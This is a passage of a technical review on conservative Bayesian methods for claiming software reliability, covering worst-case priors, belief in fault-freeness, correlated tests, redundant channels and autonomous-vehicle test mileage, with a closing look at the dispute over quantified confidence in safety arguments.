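Because the long-term guarantee depends heavily on α, an assessor needs good reasons for the value chosen. One source of evidence is the developer's record. If an organisation has produced similar products by the same process and all of them proved fault-free, the next one may be fault-free too. For an assessor with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, reaching the 95% in Bloomfield and Rushby's example would take 18 fault-free products in a row. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure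 how similar two software projects are.

No one can be certain that the earlier products were fault-free either, because even years of operation without a failure would show only that their pfds were probably very low. Strigini and Povyakalo propose replacing the belief in a pfd of exactly 0 with belief in a pfd close to 0, which works as long as the prediction does not extend too far. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, base claims about fault-freeness on the operating experience of similar systems.

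Verification can also support a claim that software is fault-free. If a method is known from experience to catch a specific, high percentage of faults, an assessor who can estimate how many there were at the start can calculate a probability that none remain. Formal proof is the strongest form of verification, but proofs can contain errors, and a correct proof shows only that the program meets its written specification, which may omit something that matters in the real plant. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where it yet did.

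Expensive development and checking are not enough by themselves. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that an expert's sense of how often such efforts succeed is also hard to trust, since specialists in critical software rarely learn the true pfds of the products they judge. They acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and expect their approach to be most useful at first to organisations that keep their own good records.

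## Where the guarantee of conservatism stops

The plug-in value is guaranteed to be conservative only as an estimate of the probability that the software will fail on the next demand, and only if the tests were independent and none of them failed. The guarantee may not hold when engineers combine several such values.

### A prior that is worst for only one question

The expert discussed earlier is 99% confident that the pfd is no greater than 0.0005. After 50 failure-free demands, the plug-in value falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573. A regulator might instead ask this expert how likely the pfd is to exceed 0.001. The worst case for this question puts the 1% doubt just above 0.001, because a program that only just exceeds the limit is more likely to pass the tests than one that exceeds it by more. The probability is then 0.98%, so the 50 tests have removed almost none of the doubt. An analyst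 who reused the prior behind the plug-in value, which puts the doubt at a pfd of about 0.02, would get only 0.37%.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show the same mistake with accident rates for autonomous vehicles. Using the prior for the average to calculate a confidence, or the reverse, gives optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute".

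Bishop and colleagues had warned of this in 2011. They said, for example, that nobody should estimate the probability of surviving m future demands as (1 − h)ᵐ. That estimate is conservative, since by Jensen's inequality the average of (1 − P)ᵐ is never less than (1 − h)ᵐ, but it can be far too low. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 failure-free demands, h is 0.00019, which gives a 15% chance of surviving another 10,000 demands, although the belief in fault-freeness alone guarantees at least 50%.

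The same paper contains an error in the dangerous direction. It lists a "conservative" probability that the software is fault-free after testing, and Bishop and colleagues calculate this from the prior that is worst for the average pfd. For α = 0.5, x = 0.01, y = 0.0005 and 1,000 failure-free demands, they report 0.623. The lowest value consistent with the expert's beliefs is

α / [(1 − x − α) + x(1 − y)ⁿ + α],

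which works out at about 0.502. To keep the probability of fault-freeness low, faulty programs must pass the tests as easily as possible. The worst case therefore puts the remaining confident belief just above 0 and the doubt just above y. A thousand successes have then raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.502.

More failure-free testing hardly raises worst-case confidence in fault-freeness, which never exceeds α/(1 − x), here 0.505. This is because no test can distinguish a fault-free program from one with a minute pfd. Bishop and colleagues state instead that enough failure-free demands bring confidence in fault-freeness as close to certainty as anyone likes. Strigini and Povyakalo warned in 2013 that it would be wrong to take a probability of fault-freeness from a prior chosen for another purpose. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015),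 Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues derived the correct formula and called the result disappointing. Three of the four had worked on the 2011 paper.

Their remedy is to ask the expert to rule out unreasonable priors before testing. They argue that few people would believe a faulty program has a 20% chance of a pfd of exactly 0.1234. They try replacing the lumps of belief with a smooth, single-peaked curve from the Beta family, a standard set of distributions between 0 and 1. For an expert with α = 0.5 and 99% confidence in 0.001, the worst-case probability that the program is fault-free becomes 0.557 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.964 after 100,000. Without the restriction, it is only 0.505 after 100,000.

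Much of that gain comes from the curve. The worst curve Zhao and colleagues find gives a faulty program less than a 4% chance of having a pfd below 10⁻⁵. The expert never said this and might well dispute it, since some software faults very rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues offer the Beta family only as an illustration, and they accept that a lump of probability can be reasonable when a known rare event, such as a leap second, is likely to make the software fail.

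### Prior beliefs and observed failures

Even when the prior fits the question, the stated belief can matter more than the tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues compare their results with a RAND Corporation study of how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as those drivers.

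Zhao and colleagues add a prior confidence θ that the vehicle has met an engineering goal ε, a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human rate p. In the worst case, the prior puts probability θ at ε and the rest just above p. Driving n miles without a fatality then multiplies the odds that the goal has been met by about eⁿ⁽ᵖ⁻ᵋ⁾, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, which must slightly more than double. That takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

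The sevenfold difference comes entirely from what each assessor believed before the first mile. Simulation and verification of a simple safety monitor could support some of that belief, but Zhao and colleagues say that how to support a strong enough belief still needs investigation. More modest claims are easier to test. For a vehicle in a restricted setting, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, 90% prior confidence that the goal is met reduces the requirement from about 3,000 failure-free miles to under 1,000.

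After a software update, the required mileage also depends on how sure the developer is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its required 69 million miles. If the developer is certain, the new version needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs more than 170 million. The 80% case requires more miles than the old version needed from scratch because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief that the version being tested meets the goal.

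All of these figures apply only when no failure has been observed. Suppose the expert with 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005 sees one failure among a million successes. The expert's stated belief is consistent with placing the whole 99% at a pfd of 0. Fault-free software cannot fail, so the failure rules out a pfd of 0 and leaves only the 1% doubt, which could lie arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. The plug-in value is therefore 1, and no number of further successes will lower it.

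Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no vehicle can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine could always fail. With one fatality and 90% prior confidence in the goal, they need 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. With a uniform prior, they would need 1.15 billion. But their result depends on the assumed floor. The same formula with a floor of 10⁻¹⁸ gives about 5.6 billion miles, and no one could tell from road data which floor is right.

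Salako and Muhammad describe the general fix, which is to state beliefs for at least three pfd intervals. The middle interval covers software that is very reliable but not perfect, so a failure does not reduce the belief placed there to zero. In their example, the target is about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. One assessor holds a full uniform prior, while the other states only how much belief that prior gives to pfds below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

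| Failures seen | Total demands needed, full uniform prior | Total demands needed, three stated shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |

Leaving the shape of the prior unstated makes the test about ten times longer when nothing fails. A failure now adds a finite number of demands, about 5,500 here, but the number depends on where the assessor sets the interval boundaries. If the middle interval ends at 10⁻⁵ instead, the test takes 40,440 demands without a failure and 62,567 with one.

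Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that after fixing a fault, it is more cautious to keep the whole test record and assume that the fix made no difference than to start counting again from zero. If the first demand fails, a tester with the uniform prior needs 9,229 demands in all when keeping the record, compared with 4,603 when starting again.

### When the tests are not independent

Independent results are plausible for a reactor protection system, but other systems receive long runs of similar inputs, and a run that enters a faulty region may stay there for some time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor be partly unsure about independence.

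They use a 1973 model by Klotz whose two unknowns are the pfd and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. When λ = 1, the software repeats its first result indefinitely. A program with a pfd of 0.01 would then have a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests, compared with about 0.004% if the tests were independent.

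In their main example, the assessor wants to show a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative. If the assessor assumed independence, confidence would rise toward certainty as failure-free tests accumulated. The conservative confidence is close to the confidence under independence at first, but then peaks and falls toward zero. This fall happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation a nonzero probability.

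Under their assumptions, a long enough run of successes rules out almost every program whose test results are independent, including those that meet the target, because even a program with a small probability of failure on demand (pfd) eventually fails. The remaining programs have positively correlated results, and in the worst case all of them have pfds above the target. Negative correlation has no visible effect because it makes a long run without failures less likely.

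Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which a belief in fault-freeness brings the two confidences much closer together. Successes never reduce this belief, α, so if the assessor assigns probability φ to positive correlation, the worst-case confidence levels off at no less than α/(α + φ), which is 91% for α = 0.5 and φ = 0.05.

Evidence that limits λ would also help. For a small pfd, n correlated tests provide about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. An assessor who could show that λ is at most 0.9, perhaps because the system resets between tests, would need roughly ten times as many tests as if they were independent, but confidence would keep rising with more tests. Confidence falls toward zero because λ is allowed to be 1, which an assessor may have good grounds to rule out.

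Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the analysis to tests with some failures. They find that an assessor who begins with too little confidence should not test at all, since even favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence. Assuming independence is sometimes conservative. In some cases, an assessor should have less confidence in a system that has never failed than in one that has failed a few times. A possible reason, under the Klotz model, is that a failure followed by a success proves that the software does not simply repeat its first result.

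### Adding and multiplying plug-in values

Bishop and colleagues write that an expert who uses a plug-in value in a larger calculation can know that any claim about the wider system will be conservative too. This is true when the whole system fails if any part fails. If a system needs three programs and each has a plug-in value of 0.000573, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, about 0.0017, however their failures are related. The stated confidence in each program must take account of the others' test results, because those results can change what an assessor should believe about it.

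With redundant channels, however, the system fails only if both channels do, and multiplying their plug-in values can understate the probability of that. Before any tests, multiplying two plug-in values of 0.010495 gives about 0.00011. But the 1% doubt about each channel may have the same source, such as an incorrect requirement given to both design teams. In the worst case, there is then a 1% chance that both channels always fail, so the joint figure is about 0.01, roughly ninety times the product.

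Without evidence about how the channels' failures are related, the only guaranteed bound on the probability that both fail is the smaller of the two plug-in values. At Sizewell B, where the figures were 10⁻³ for the software and 10⁻⁴ for the simpler secondary system, that bound would be 10⁻⁴. Any lower figure requires an argument that the two systems are unlikely to fail together.

Zhao and colleagues cite experiments and theory showing that separately developed programs cannot simply be assumed to fail independently, because a demand that is hard for one may be hard for the other. They describe an alternative by Littlewood and Rushby for a complex channel A backed by a channel B simple enough that it could be fault-free. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B contains a fault. Whether B contains a fault does not vary from demand to demand, so multiplying the two probabilities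 is easier to justify. If A has a known pfd of 0.001 and B is known to have a 10% chance of containing a fault, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 0.0001.

In practice an assessor is unsure of both numbers, and the same doubt may again affect both. Littlewood and Povyakalo found bounds that do not require the assessor to say how the doubts are related, but these bounds are more conservative. Testing B does little to reduce its 10% chance of having a fault, because confidence in fault-freeness is limited to α/(1 − x). If the assessor is 99% confident that B's pfd is below some small value, even unlimited testing without failure would reduce the 10% only to about 9%.

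### The dispute over quantified confidence

The bound without tests, x + y − xy, equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The next demand succeeds if the expert's claim is true, which has probability 1 − x, and the program then works, which has probability at least 1 − y. Multiplying probabilities in this way gives the confidence in a chain of steps. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same kind of product to get from evidence to a claim, multiplying the probability of the claim given the evidence by the confidence in the conditions that make the inference valid.

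Bloomfield and Rushby once calculated confidence in a whole safety argument by multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim, or by adding up the doubts where claims might be correlated. With twenty supporting claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying gives 82% and adding the doubts gives 80%. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always very low at the top of a large argument and hardly depend on how the argument is built. For example, if testing and static analysis both address the same possible fault, having both should raise confidence, but multiplying lowers it. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the supporting claims are related.

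Graydon and Holloway doubt that such numbers are worth calculating. They object that quantified confidence gives a false sense of precision, and they have published counterexamples to several methods. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't apply to their method, and that they check the logic of an argument before attaching numbers to it. They argue that words can mislead too, since officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

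The objection about precision applies to the 2011 method too, since few experts could say whether they are 95% or 99% confident. But they do not have to choose. The plug-in value never falls as doubt rises, so an expert who will say only "at least 95%" can use the value for 95%. That value is safe if the right confidence is higher, but not if it is lower.
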